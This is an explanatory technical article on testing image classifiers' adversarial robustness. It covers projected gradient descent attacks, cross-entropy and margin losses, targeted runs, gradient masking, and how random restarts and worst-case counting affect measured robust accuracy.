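# Random restarts and multiple-target attacks in testing the adversarial robustness of classifiers

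## What an attack-based robustness test measures

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, and somebody who knows the network can make most of them misclassify a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. They usually measure how well a classifier resists such changes by attacking it, picture by picture, and counting how often the attack fails. The count depends on the attack as well as on the classifier, and a weak attack fails more often, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

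### Robust accuracy

Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* divides them into ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck, and sets 10,000 pictures aside for testing. The classifier receives each picture as a list $x$ of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each of three colours at each pixel. It turns this list into $C$ raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_C$, called logits, one per class, and predicts the class with the highest logit.

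The attacker may change the picture only within a limit $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. The allowed region around $x$ is

$$S(x) = \{\, x' \in [0,1]^d : |x'_j - x_j| \le \epsilon \ \text{for every } j \,\}$$

where $d$ is the length of the list. Mathematicians call the second condition an $\ell_\infty$ ("ell-infinity") ball. It has the shape of a box with $x$ at its centre, and the first condition trims the box wherever it would leave the range of valid pixel values. On CIFAR-10 the common budget is $\epsilon = 8/255$. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128, and all 3,072 values may move at once.

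*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that researchers choose such budgets so that the true class of the picture stays the same throughout the region. Such a box is a crude model of what a real attacker would do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) concedes this but argues that a classifier that fails inside the box will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too.

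Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly at every point in the allowed region. This region includes the unchanged picture, so robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary ("clean") accuracy.

The gap between clean and robust accuracy can be very large. A late-2020 version of the RobustBench leaderboard (*A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*) lists an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. The best-known remedy is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) formulated in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. An attack changes each training picture to raise the network's loss, and the training procedure then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the changed pictures. Their network scores 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy on the same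 leaderboard. Defences have since improved but remain incomplete. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 defended CIFAR-10 models with an average robust accuracy of 53.44%. The best reached 75.28%, with 93.6% on clean pictures.

Three other test sets appear often in this literature. The budgets below come from Mądry and colleagues for MNIST and from the RobustBench leaderboards for the rest, though some papers use different ones.

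| Test set | Content | Classes | Common budget $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits | 10 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour pictures of animals and vehicles | 10 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | pictures of the same size in finer categories | 100 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | larger photographs of many kinds of object | 1,000 | 4/255 |

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

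It is infeasible to check every picture in the box. With $\epsilon = 8/255$, each colour value can take up to 17 whole-number levels, so the box around a single CIFAR-10 picture holds up to $17^{3072}$ distinct pictures, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. Some exact methods avoid checking every picture, but they do not scale to large networks. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no efficient general method is known or expected.

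Random sampling does not help much either. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has about a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, but someone who deliberately searches for one may find it at once. Robustness tests therefore rely on attacks, which search the region for a point that the classifier gets wrong.

The two possible outcomes of such a search carry very different weight. If the attack finds an adversarial example, the matter is closed for that picture, because anyone can feed the altered picture to the classifier and see the wrong answer. If the attack finds nothing, there may be nothing to find, or the search may have missed it. A tester who counts every survivor as robust therefore counts all the truly robust pictures plus an unknown number of others:

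$$\text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, but an experiment can only show that particular attacks failed.

Mądry and colleagues' results show how far the bound can move while the network stays the same. Their CIFAR-10 model kept 56.1% accuracy under a one-step attack, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. All three figures are valid upper bounds, but the first two are loose. Mądry's group also put a model online as a public challenge, where a standard attack left it with 45.21% accuracy. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) lowered that to 44.03% in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*.

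Certification methods prove that no allowed change to a particular picture can alter the classifier's answer. The share of pictures with such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy. According to Croce and colleagues, these bounds are often far below the true robust accuracy, especially for networks that were not trained with certification in mind, and the RobustBench leaderboards report only upper bounds.

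Many papers use the term "robust accuracy" for the measured figure. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026), for instance, defines it as the percentage of test samples that the model classifies correctly under attack. This shorthand is reasonable, but it means that two papers that run different attacks report different quantities under the same name.

### What the attack maximises

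An attack needs a direction in which to search, and the event of interest offers none. A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, and a tiny change to the picture almost always leaves it as it was. Attackers therefore maximise a surrogate loss, a smooth quantity that tends to rise as the classifier comes closer to an error. Two surrogates dominate. For a picture whose true class is $y$, the cross-entropy loss is

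$$L_{\text{CE}}(z, y) = -z_y + \log \sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{z_i}$$

and the margin loss is

$$L_{\text{margin}}(z, y) = \max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y$$

Most classifiers minimise cross-entropy loss during training. It equals $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the true class. The margin loss is the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit. Many papers call it the CW loss after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who popularised it.

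Suppose a three-class network, given a picture of a cat, produces the logits 2 for cat, 1 for dog and −1 for frog. The margin loss is 1 − 2 = −1, and the cross-entropy is about 0.35. The margin loss crosses zero exactly when a wrong class overtakes the right one, so its sign shows whether the attack has succeeded. Cross-entropy has no such threshold. With ten classes, the answer is always correct when the cross-entropy is below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ and always wrong when it is above $\log 10 \approx 2.30$, but between those values it can be either, depending on how the remaining probability is spread over the wrong classes.

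The choice of loss matters more for some models than for others. Gowal and colleagues found that cross-entropy and the margin loss do about equally well on most models, with the margin loss slightly ahead on some. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a larger difference. They ran the same kind of gradient attack on 43 defended models, and it left an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin loss. Some of these models used defences that disturb the gradients an attack relies on, which probably explains much of the gap.

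### Targeted and untargeted attacks

Both losses above belong to untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong class. A targeted attack pushes the picture towards one wrong class $t$ that the attacker has chosen in advance. The tutorial SecML-Torch's *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks* uses the example of a ship that the classifier must take for a dog. One way to do this is to minimise the cross-entropy with respect to the label "dog". Another is to maximise the logit difference

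$$L_t(z, y) = z_t - z_y$$

The margin loss is the largest of these logit differences over all wrong classes. An untargeted attack on the margin loss therefore pushes the input toward whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, while a targeted attack keeps pushing toward its chosen class even when another wrong class has a higher logit.

A targeted attack in the strict sense succeeds only if the classifier predicts the target class $t$. This is harder than causing an error of any kind, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, accordingly describe untargeted attacks as less powerful. A robustness test, however, can count any error as a success. Once $z_t$ exceeds $z_y$, the true class no longer has the highest logit, so the classifier is wrong even if it predicts a third class. A tester can therefore target several wrong classes in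 turn and count success with any of them, which makes the set of targeted runs an untargeted attack. The number of wrong classes targeted, $T$, can be at most $C - 1$, which is nine on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet.

### One step of projected gradient descent

The standard tool for the search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Its name notwithstanding, it climbs: each step raises the surrogate loss $\hat{L}$ and then returns the result to the allowed region. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget the usual update is

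$$x^{(k+1)} = \operatorname{Proj}_{S(x)}\!\Big( x^{(k)} + \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}\big( \nabla_{x^{(k)}} \hat{L}(f(x^{(k)}), y) \big) \Big)$$

Here $f$ is the network, $x^{(k)}$ is the altered picture after $k$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\operatorname{Proj}_{S(x)}$ replaces a point with the nearest point in the allowed region.

Each step begins with a forward pass through the network, which computes the logits and the loss. A backward pass then computes the gradient. For each of the 3,072 colour values, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose slightly. Computing the gradient this way requires full knowledge of the network, which is called the "white-box" setting. The sign function keeps only the sign of each rate, so every value with a nonzero rate moves up or down by the same amount $\alpha$.

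The projection comes last, and for a box it clips each value separately. Suppose the step size is 2 levels and a colour value that started at 120 is now 127. If the gradient there is positive, the step moves the value to 129, and the projection returns it to 128, the edge of its range. A neighbouring value that moves from 118 to 116 is still inside its own range, so it stays at 116.

Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against seven steps of size 2/255 and used twenty steps in their hardest test. Budgets have grown since, and *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, takes 100 steps by default, with the same limit of 8/255 and the same step size. The fast gradient sign method, mentioned earlier, takes only one step of the full size $\epsilon$ from the original picture.

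### The full attack

A complete attack wraps this update in an outer loop. The version that Gowal and colleagues set out runs as follows for each test picture:

1. Choose a surrogate loss.
2. Draw a starting point at random from the allowed region.
3. Take $K$ PGD steps from there.
4. Compare every point along the way with the best one so far, and keep the better.
5. Begin again with a fresh starting point, and if desired a different loss, until the attack has made $R$ runs.

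One pass through the first four items is a run. $R$ is the number of random restarts, and by convention it includes the first run, so "10 restarts" means ten runs in all. If the goal is only to find out whether the classifier errs, the loop can stop at the first successful run. The picture counts as robust only if every run fails, so further runs can lower the measured accuracy but never raise it.

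Each attack step takes one forward and one backward pass. An untargeted attack with $R$ restarts of $K$ steps each needs at most $K \times R$ steps per image. With 20 steps and 10 restarts, that is 200 steps per image, or two million for the whole CIFAR-10 test set. A multiple-target attack with $R$ restarts for each of $T$ classes needs up to $K \times R \times T$ steps per image. One of the attacks by Gowal and colleagues ran 20 restarts of 1,000 steps for each of the nine wrong classes, or up to 180,000 steps per image.

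Implementations of the loop can differ even when they share a name. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks under a common compute limit and reported that many attack libraries return the point from the last step instead of the best one. The paper scored each attack by how closely its results matched the best that all the attacks together achieved at each perturbation size. Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in another. According to the paper, such inconsistencies often result from details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss.

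## Why a single run misses adversarial examples

Each step of a PGD run uses only the gradient at the current point, so the run is a local search and can end on a correctly classified image even when the allowed region contains an adversarial example elsewhere. This commonly happens because the surrogate loss has several local maxima, the margin loss steers the run towards a class that the classifier cannot be made to predict within that region, the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, or the step size is unsuitable. A tester needs to know which of these caused the failure, because repeating the run from a new start helps with only some of them.

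### Several local maxima

A local maximum is a point where the loss is higher than at every allowed point nearby. A run tends to finish at whichever local maximum is uphill from its starting point. Gowal and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier whose input is a single number. The following values reproduce the behaviour of their example.

The true class is 0 and the wrong classes are 1 and 2. The attacker may change the input by any amount $\delta$ between −1 and 1, and the two logit differences are

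$$z_1 - z_0 = -1 + 0.5\,\delta \qquad\qquad z_2 - z_0 = -1 - 1.5\,\delta$$

The margin loss is the larger of the two.

| $\delta$ | $z_1 - z_0$ | $z_2 - z_0$ | Margin loss | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | wrong (class 2) |
| −0.5 | −1.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | right |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | right |
| 0.5 | −0.75 | −1.75 | −0.75 | right |
| 1 | −0.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 | right |

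The loss is shaped like a lopsided V, with its lowest point at $\delta = 0$ and a local maximum at each end. The classifier misclassifies the input when $\delta$ falls below −2/3, so only the left maximum is an adversarial example.

Suppose the step size is 0.25 and the random start is −0.1. The loss rises to the left, so the run moves to −0.35, −0.6 and −0.85, where the margin loss is 0.275 and the attack has succeeded. From a start at 0.4, the loss rises to the right. The run moves to 0.65 and 0.9, and the next step would take it to 1.15, which the projection brings back to 1. It stays there for all remaining steps, with a margin loss of −0.5. Although an adversarial example always exists, one run finds it with a probability of only 50%, because half of all starts lie on the wrong side of the V. Two independent runs both fail 25% of the time, so at least one succeeds 75% of the time.

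In this example, the V comes from the switch between two wrong classes. Deep networks can have several local maxima even when the attack follows a single logit difference, because their logits curve inside the allowed region. To see how much, Gowal's group collected the gradients of each logit at a hundred random points around ten test pictures. In a perfectly linear network, a logit's gradient would be the same everywhere. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks came close to that, but the MNIST network by Mądry and colleagues did not. Gowal's group concludes that attacks on the MNIST network need many starts to avoid poor local maxima.

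### Pull towards a class that cannot win

In the example above, the logit difference for class 1 never rises above −0.5 inside the allowed region, so no permitted change can make the classifier output "1". Yet class 1 is the leading wrong class for every positive $\delta$, so the gradient of the margin loss there points towards class 1 and away from class 2, the only wrong class the attack can reach.

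A run that maximises $z_2 - z_0$ instead reaches $\delta = -1$ from any start, because that difference slopes the same way everywhere. Gowal and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear models.

Good starts are rarer in their harder variant, which keeps class 1 as it was and sets $z_2 - z_0 = -6.5 - 7\delta$. At the unchanged input, class 2 is much further from winning than class 1, with a difference of −6.5 against −1. It still wins at the far left, where its difference reaches 0.5. But it becomes the leading wrong class only below $\delta \approx -0.73$, where about 13% of random starts fall. Two starts succeed about 25% of the time, and a tester would need about 21 to reach 95%. A single run aimed at class 2 always succeeds.

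To find out how often this happens, Gowal's group drew a million random three-class linear classifiers and attacked each with the margin loss from two starts. The attack found an error for 96.16% of the inputs that had one. It always succeeded when both wrong classes could win somewhere in the region, but the rate fell to 92.39% when only one could. In tests with more classes, the attack again did worse when fewer of the wrong classes could win. This is a problem for robustness testing, since a robust classifier leaves few wrong classes that can win. Random linear classifiers are very different from trained networks, though, so these percentages do not apply to trained networks.

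The margin loss can also misdirect a run even when the leading wrong class is the right target. The loss adds the highest wrong-class logit to the negative of the true-class logit. If one term's gradient is much larger than the other's, it decides the sign of the sum at most pixels, and the other term barely affects the step. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) proposes an attack that starts each restart by maximising only one of the terms, alternating between them across restarts, and switches to the full margin loss after a set number of steps. The paper treats a large gap between the results of this attack and ordinary PGD as a sign that a model has imbalanced gradients, and notes that many defended models do not.

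### Vanishing gradients

Cross-entropy can fail for a more mundane reason, which is that computers store numbers with limited precision. The failure follows from the formula for its gradient. Write $p_i$ for the probability that the network assigns to class $i$, so that $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Differentiating the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1 \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial z_i} = p_i \quad (i \ne y)$$

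The chain rule carries this back to the picture $x$. Since the probabilities sum to 1, $1 - p_y$ equals the sum of the wrong-class probabilities, and the terms combine:

$$\nabla_x L_{\text{CE}} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i = \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\, \nabla_x (z_i - z_y)$$

The cross-entropy gradient is therefore a sum of the gradients of all the logit differences, each weighted by the probability of its wrong class. In the first one-dimensional example, this weighting weakens the pull of class 1 but does not remove it. The bottom of the V moves from 0 to about 0.55, and a single random start succeeds about 77% of the time.

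When the network is almost certain of the true class, all these weights are close to zero, and a pixel's computed gradient may round to exactly zero. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it can still move a pixel whose gradient is tiny, but not one whose gradient has rounded to zero.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes such a case in networks that detect whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. For one picture of a filled bubble, a network produced the logits 49.2 and −48.6, which make the probability of the wrong class about $3 \times 10^{-43}$. 32-bit floating-point arithmetic keeps full precision only down to about $10^{-38}$, and the probability was rounded to zero. With $p_y$ equal to 1 and the other probability equal to 0, both derivatives above are zero. The backward pass multiplies everything by them, so the gradient is zero at every pixel. A similar picture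 with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 still gave a usable gradient.

Rounding can distort the gradient well before the gradient becomes zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1 once the total probability of the wrong classes falls below about $3 \times 10^{-8}$. The gradient then loses its term for the true class but keeps the terms for the wrong classes, so the step points in a different direction from the one given by the formula.

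A network can have this problem without being any harder to fool. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 100, for example, keeps the ranking of the classes the same for every picture, so the rescaled network makes the same mistakes and has the same adversarial examples. But for the earlier picture of a cat with logits 2, 1 and −1, the probability of "dog" falls from about 26% to about $4 \times 10^{-44}$, which is small enough to vanish.

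Croce and Hein tested this on a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. For each divisor, they ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss against 1,000 test images, with a budget of 0.031, and counted the zeros in the gradients. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack barely lowered the measured accuracy. Dividing the logits alone lowered it sharply, although the classifier's decisions did not change.

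On the full test set, the network's accuracy on clean images was 81.30%. The cross-entropy version of Auto-PGD lowered it only to 79.67%, while AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's fixed set of four attacks, lowered it to 40.22%. About half of the robustness measured with the cross-entropy attack was therefore an artefact of that attack.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, repeated the comparison with a remedy that sets the scale automatically. At each step, it divides the logits by the gap between the two highest ones before applying cross-entropy. While the classifier is still right, the wrong classes then have a combined probability of at least 27%, so the scale of the logits cannot make the gradient vanish. On Atzmon's network, accuracy under attack was 79.12% with plain cross-entropy and 40.15% with the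 rescaled version.

On the other 14 CIFAR-10 networks tested under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, rescaling lowered the figure by about 0.5 to 3.2 points. Yu and colleagues also attribute these smaller gains to arithmetic errors. That is less certain, because rescaling also changes how much weight each wrong class receives in the gradient, which could improve an attack even if the arithmetic were exact.

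### Gradient masking

Vanishing gradients are one form of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attacker but its adversarial examples remain. Some defences cause gradient masking by design or by accident. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes how it arises in heavily quantised networks, which round their internal numbers to a few levels to save memory. A rounding function is flat except where it jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Other models add randomness to their answers, so the gradient changes from one evaluation to the next.

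Masking can occur in networks without a defence. The ballot networks had none, but one of them, trained only on clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles, gave a zero gradient at the first step for all 1,000 such bubbles in the test. Training settings can also cause masking. *Auto-ART* cites work that traces inflated robustness figures for TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, to masking under certain settings. It adds that no single procedure yet covers every kind of model.

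One way to detect masking is to enlarge the budget. A larger box contains every picture in the smaller one, so true robust accuracy cannot rise as $\epsilon$ grows. Yet under a cross-entropy attack, one ballot network's accuracy rose from 16.8% at 4/255 to 30.4% at 8/255 and 64.7% at 16/255. An attack on the margin loss reduced it to zero at all three budgets.

An attacker with a budget of 255/255 can replace the image with any other, so the true accuracy under attack must be zero for any network that ever gives more than one answer. Yet one network's measured accuracy was still 100% under the cross-entropy attack. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a routine check, in which the attack is run with no limit on the change. If it still fails, the fault lies with the attack.

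Another check is to replace the gradient with random noise. *Keep It Real* (2025) examines defences that compress and reconstruct a picture before classifying it. For one compressor, random noise gave results comparable to those from the real gradient, so the real gradient had contained little useful information.

A tester can also compare PGD with an attack that estimates a direction from the model's outputs alone. This attack has less information than PGD, so it should do worse. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), a study of classifiers that compare each input with stored training examples, reports that it did worse on all but one type of model and concludes that only this type masks its gradients. If the gradient-free attack does better than PGD, that is good evidence of masking, but a worse result is weaker evidence of its absence because both attacks may be missing the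 same adversarial examples.

### A badly chosen step size

Even with a sound gradient, a run can miss adversarial examples if its steps are the wrong length. In the first one-dimensional example, 20 steps of 0.01 cover at most 0.2, so a run that starts at −0.1 heads in the right direction but stops at −0.3, short of the errors that begin at −2/3. If the steps are too long, say $2\epsilon$, every pixel with a nonzero gradient jumps to the edge of its range. The run then visits little except the corners of the box and can miss adversarial examples between them. A fixed step may also leave a run cycling among the same few points.

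The best step size varies between networks. Croce and Hein ran PGD on the cross-entropy loss with step sizes of $\epsilon/10$, $\epsilon/4$ and $2\epsilon$, using 100 iterations and five restarts each time. For Mądry's CIFAR-10 network the choice made little difference, with accuracies of 44.93%, 44.83% and 46.46%. The accuracy of a defence by Mustafa and colleagues was 17.04% with the smallest step size and only 4.39% with the largest. For a defence by Chan and colleagues, the smallest step size worked better, reducing accuracy to 1.89%, compared with 9.67% for the largest. Croce and Hein suspect that gradient masking occurs in the networks where the largest step size works best, and that PGD with such large steps amounts to a partly informed random search.

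Gowal and colleagues report that the usual attack, which takes fixed steps of about $\epsilon/10$ on the cross-entropy loss, was suboptimal on every network and data set they had tried over a year. On the public leaderboard for Mądry's MNIST network, an attack with 50 restarts of 100 steps had reduced accuracy to 89.62%. Their version, with the same number of restarts and steps but better settings, reduced it to 89.03%.

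Pintor and colleagues judge that a run has stopped too early if its last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss. Such a run needs more steps or longer ones. Auto-PGD deals with steps that are too long by starting with a step of $2\epsilon$ and halving it when progress stalls. With cross-entropy, it beat the best of six fixed-step versions on 32 of 43 networks, but the average accuracy under attack, 54.00%, was less than a percentage point below that of the strongest fixed-step version.

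### Which causes new starts and new losses can cure

| Cause | New random starts | A different target or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Several local maxima | cure it if enough starts lie on the right slope | may cure it, because each loss has its own maxima |
| Pull towards a class that cannot win | cure it, but sometimes only after many runs | a run aimed at the right class removes the pull |
| Cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero | rarely help | the margin loss or rescaled logits cure it |
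| Badly chosen step size | seldom help | seldom helps |
| No loss gives a useful gradient | do not help | does not help |

New starts do little against vanishing gradients, as Atzmon's network shows. Croce and Hein measured its robust accuracy at 78.94% under cross-entropy PGD with five restarts, for all three step sizes. With the margin loss and the same number of restarts and steps, it was between 40.28% and 42.30%. A new start helps only if it lands where the network is less certain, and *Busting the Paper Ballot* warns that a run with a random start can still meet zero gradients after its first step.

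Local maxima are less clear-cut than the table suggests. If the loss is flat around most starting points, most restarts will also begin where it is flat. For runs that get stuck this way, Pintor and colleagues recommend using a different loss, but they acknowledge that finding a suitable one is hard to automate.

A poorly chosen step size usually spoils every run, and tuning it is the fix. Gowal and colleagues advise tuning the step size and the loss with a single start before using the remaining computing time for restarts.

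The case in the last row of the table needs a different kind of attack. If one part of the model has no useful derivative, the attacker can replace that part with a simple stand-in during the backward pass, or build the adversarial example on a smooth copy of the model and try it on the original. If the model is randomised, averaging the gradient over many evaluations gives a usable direction. An attacker can also do without gradients. Croce and Hein tested a defence by Xiao and colleagues whose output jumps abruptly as the picture changes. Its accuracy was 79.28% on clean pictures and 39.99% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Switching to a logit-based loss and targeting each of the nine wrong classes lowered this to 32.34%. Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's output scores, lowered it to 20.44%, and a longer search with ten restarts left 8.0% on a sample of 500 pictures.

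## Random restarts

PGD is deterministic on a network without random components, so two runs with the same settings on the same image can end differently only if they start at different points. The gain from random restarts therefore depends on the share of possible starting points that lead to an adversarial example, and this share can vary greatly between images.

### Where the runs start

Most testers draw each start uniformly from the $\ell_\infty$ box. For example, the public evaluation script *multi_restart_pgd_attack.py* adds an independent random number between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ to each colour value, then clips the result to the valid range from 0 to 255. Clipping makes the draw slightly uneven near the ends of that range. With $\epsilon$ at 8 levels, a colour value of 3 moves to somewhere between −5 and 11, and the 31% of draws that land below zero become 0. On MNIST, where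 most pixels are black, about half the draws leave a black pixel unchanged.

Almost every uniform start is very close to the surface of the box. Colour values move by $\epsilon/2$ on average, but the $\ell_\infty$ distance from the original image is the largest of the 3,072 changes. The chance that all of them stay below $0.99\,\epsilon$ is $0.99^{3072}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-14}$.

The Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack starts closer in. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, designed it to find the smallest change that causes an error, where PGD looks for any error within a fixed budget. At each step, FAB approximates the network by a linear function, moves to a nearby point where that function gives the true class and a wrong class equal scores, and biases the move towards the original image. The first run starts at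 the original image itself. Each later run starts at a random point whose distance from the original is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\min(u, \epsilon)$$

where $u$ is the size of the smallest successful change so far, and is infinite until there is one. If the best change so far has size 6/255 and the budget is 8/255, the next run starts at a distance of 3/255. The radius shrinks as the attack improves, which keeps the starts inside the region where a still smaller change would have to lie.

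Other choices of starting point depend on the attack. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) limits the Euclidean length of the change and draws random starts inside the resulting ball. *MemLoss* (2025), a variant of adversarial training, starts its training attacks at the original image plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, about 3% of its budget of 8/255. The noise is needed because the loss in those attacks measures how far the network's output has moved from its output on the original image, and the gradient of that loss is zero at the original image. Such a narrow distribution would be a poor choice for restarts, because all the runs would begin at nearly the same point. An attacker can also use the model to pick more varied starts.

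### The worst case over runs

Let $s_{ir}$ be 1 if the classifier still labels image $i$ correctly after run $r$, and 0 if the run has found an adversarial example. With $N$ images and $R$ runs, the worst-case rule gives

$$A_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{r}\, s_{ir}$$

An image adds to this figure only if it survives every run. Some testers instead compute the accuracy after each run and average the results:

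$$A_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_{ir}$$

Suppose there are two images and two runs, and the first run breaks only image A while the second breaks only image B. Each run leaves an accuracy of 50%, so averaging the runs or picking the more damaging one gives 50%. The worst-case accuracy, which counts an image as broken if either run breaks it, is 0%. This is correct because both images have adversarial examples.

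The average over runs estimates how well the classifier would hold up against an attacker who gets one random try. Its expected value is the same for any number of runs, so extra runs make it less noisy but don't tighten the bound. Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, first reported attack success averaged over several runs, then repeated the tests with three random starts per image. The success rates went up, but the comparison between the study's two network designs came out the same way.

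*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) applies the worst-case rule to three runs of 20 steps each. Its undefended network classified none of 10,000 images correctly under this attack. One run may be enough for such a network. In SecML-Torch's tutorial *Restarts and Ensembles*, each of three runs alone reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 0% on a sample of 20 images, so combining them could not lower it further.

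The rule is easy to get slightly wrong in code. After each run, *multi_restart_pgd_attack.py* keeps whichever version of the image has the highest cross-entropy loss, and it counts the image as broken if the classifier gets that version wrong. But the version with the highest loss may not be an adversarial example, even if another run found one. Suppose one run ends with a probability of 0.40 for the true class and 0.41 for a wrong class, so the classifier is wrong and the cross-entropy is about 0.92. Another run ends with 0.30 for the true class and the rest spread evenly over nine wrong classes. The classifier is right, but the cross-entropy is about 1.20, so the script keeps this version and counts the image as robust. An extra run can therefore raise the measured accuracy. Recording each success as it happens avoids the problem.

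Papers also count restarts differently. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, "5 restarts" means five for each step size. The main test uses two step sizes, so it consists of ten runs plus a one-step attack.

### The chance of success after R runs

Let $p$ be the probability that a single run from a random start finds an adversarial example for a given image. In the one-dimensional examples above, $p$ was 50% for the easier classifier and about 13% for the harder one. It depends on the image, how the tester draws the starts, and the rest of the attack, so a better loss or step size can raise it.

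One run fails with probability $1-p$. Since the starts are independent, all $R$ runs fail with probability $(1-p)^R$, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$P(\text{success}) = 1 - (1-p)^R$$

If a single run succeeds with probability $p$, a tester needs 2 runs for a 95% chance of success when $p = 0.9$, 14 when $p = 0.2$ and 299 when $p = 0.01$. For small $p$, the number is close to $3/p$. If an image has no adversarial example, $p$ is zero and no number of runs will succeed.

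A test set contains images with many different values of $p$. The expected accuracy after $R$ runs is the average chance of survival:

$$E[A_{\text{worst}}] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)^R$$

This example uses 1,000 images that the classifier labels correctly when unmodified. Of these, 500 have no adversarial example within the budget, so the true robust accuracy is 50%. Of the other 500, 300 have $p = 0.9$, 100 have $p = 0.2$ and 100 have $p = 0.01$. The middle columns show the average number of images in each attackable group for which no restart has yet found an adversarial example.

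| Runs | $p = 0.9$ (of 300) | $p = 0.2$ (of 100) | $p = 0.01$ (of 100) | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 80.0 | 99.0 | 70.9% |
| 10 | 0.0 | 10.7 | 90.4 | 60.1% |
| 20 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 81.8 | 58.3% |
| 30 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 74.0 | 57.4% |
| 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 36.6 | 53.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0% |

The first ten runs break almost all the easy images and most of the moderately hard ones. After that, nearly every attackable image left has $p = 0.01$, so each further run breaks only about one in a hundred of them. Between 20 and 30 runs, the measured accuracy falls by only 0.9 points. Enough further runs would lower it by more than 7 points, but a tester could easily conclude from the slow decline that it had stopped falling.

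The success rate of a single run is a poor guide to how many runs a test needs. The 500 attackable images have an average $p$ of 0.582. If each of them had this $p$, ten runs would break nearly all of them and lower the measured accuracy to 50.0%, but in the example it is still 60.1%. This happens because $(1-p)^R$ is convex in $p$, so by Jensen's inequality a mixture of easy and hard images leaves at least as many unbroken as a uniform set with the same average.

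The average accuracy over runs would be about 70.9% whether the tester made ten runs or a thousand. Even in the most damaging single run out of ten, accuracy would be about 70%.

### Concentrated losses and rare starts

The example assumes that, for some images, the attack succeeds only from rare starting points. An early experiment seemed to suggest that this does not happen with real networks. Mądry and colleagues took five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 uniformly random starts around each one until the loss levelled off. They tested both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. For each image and network, the final losses fell in a narrow range without outliers.

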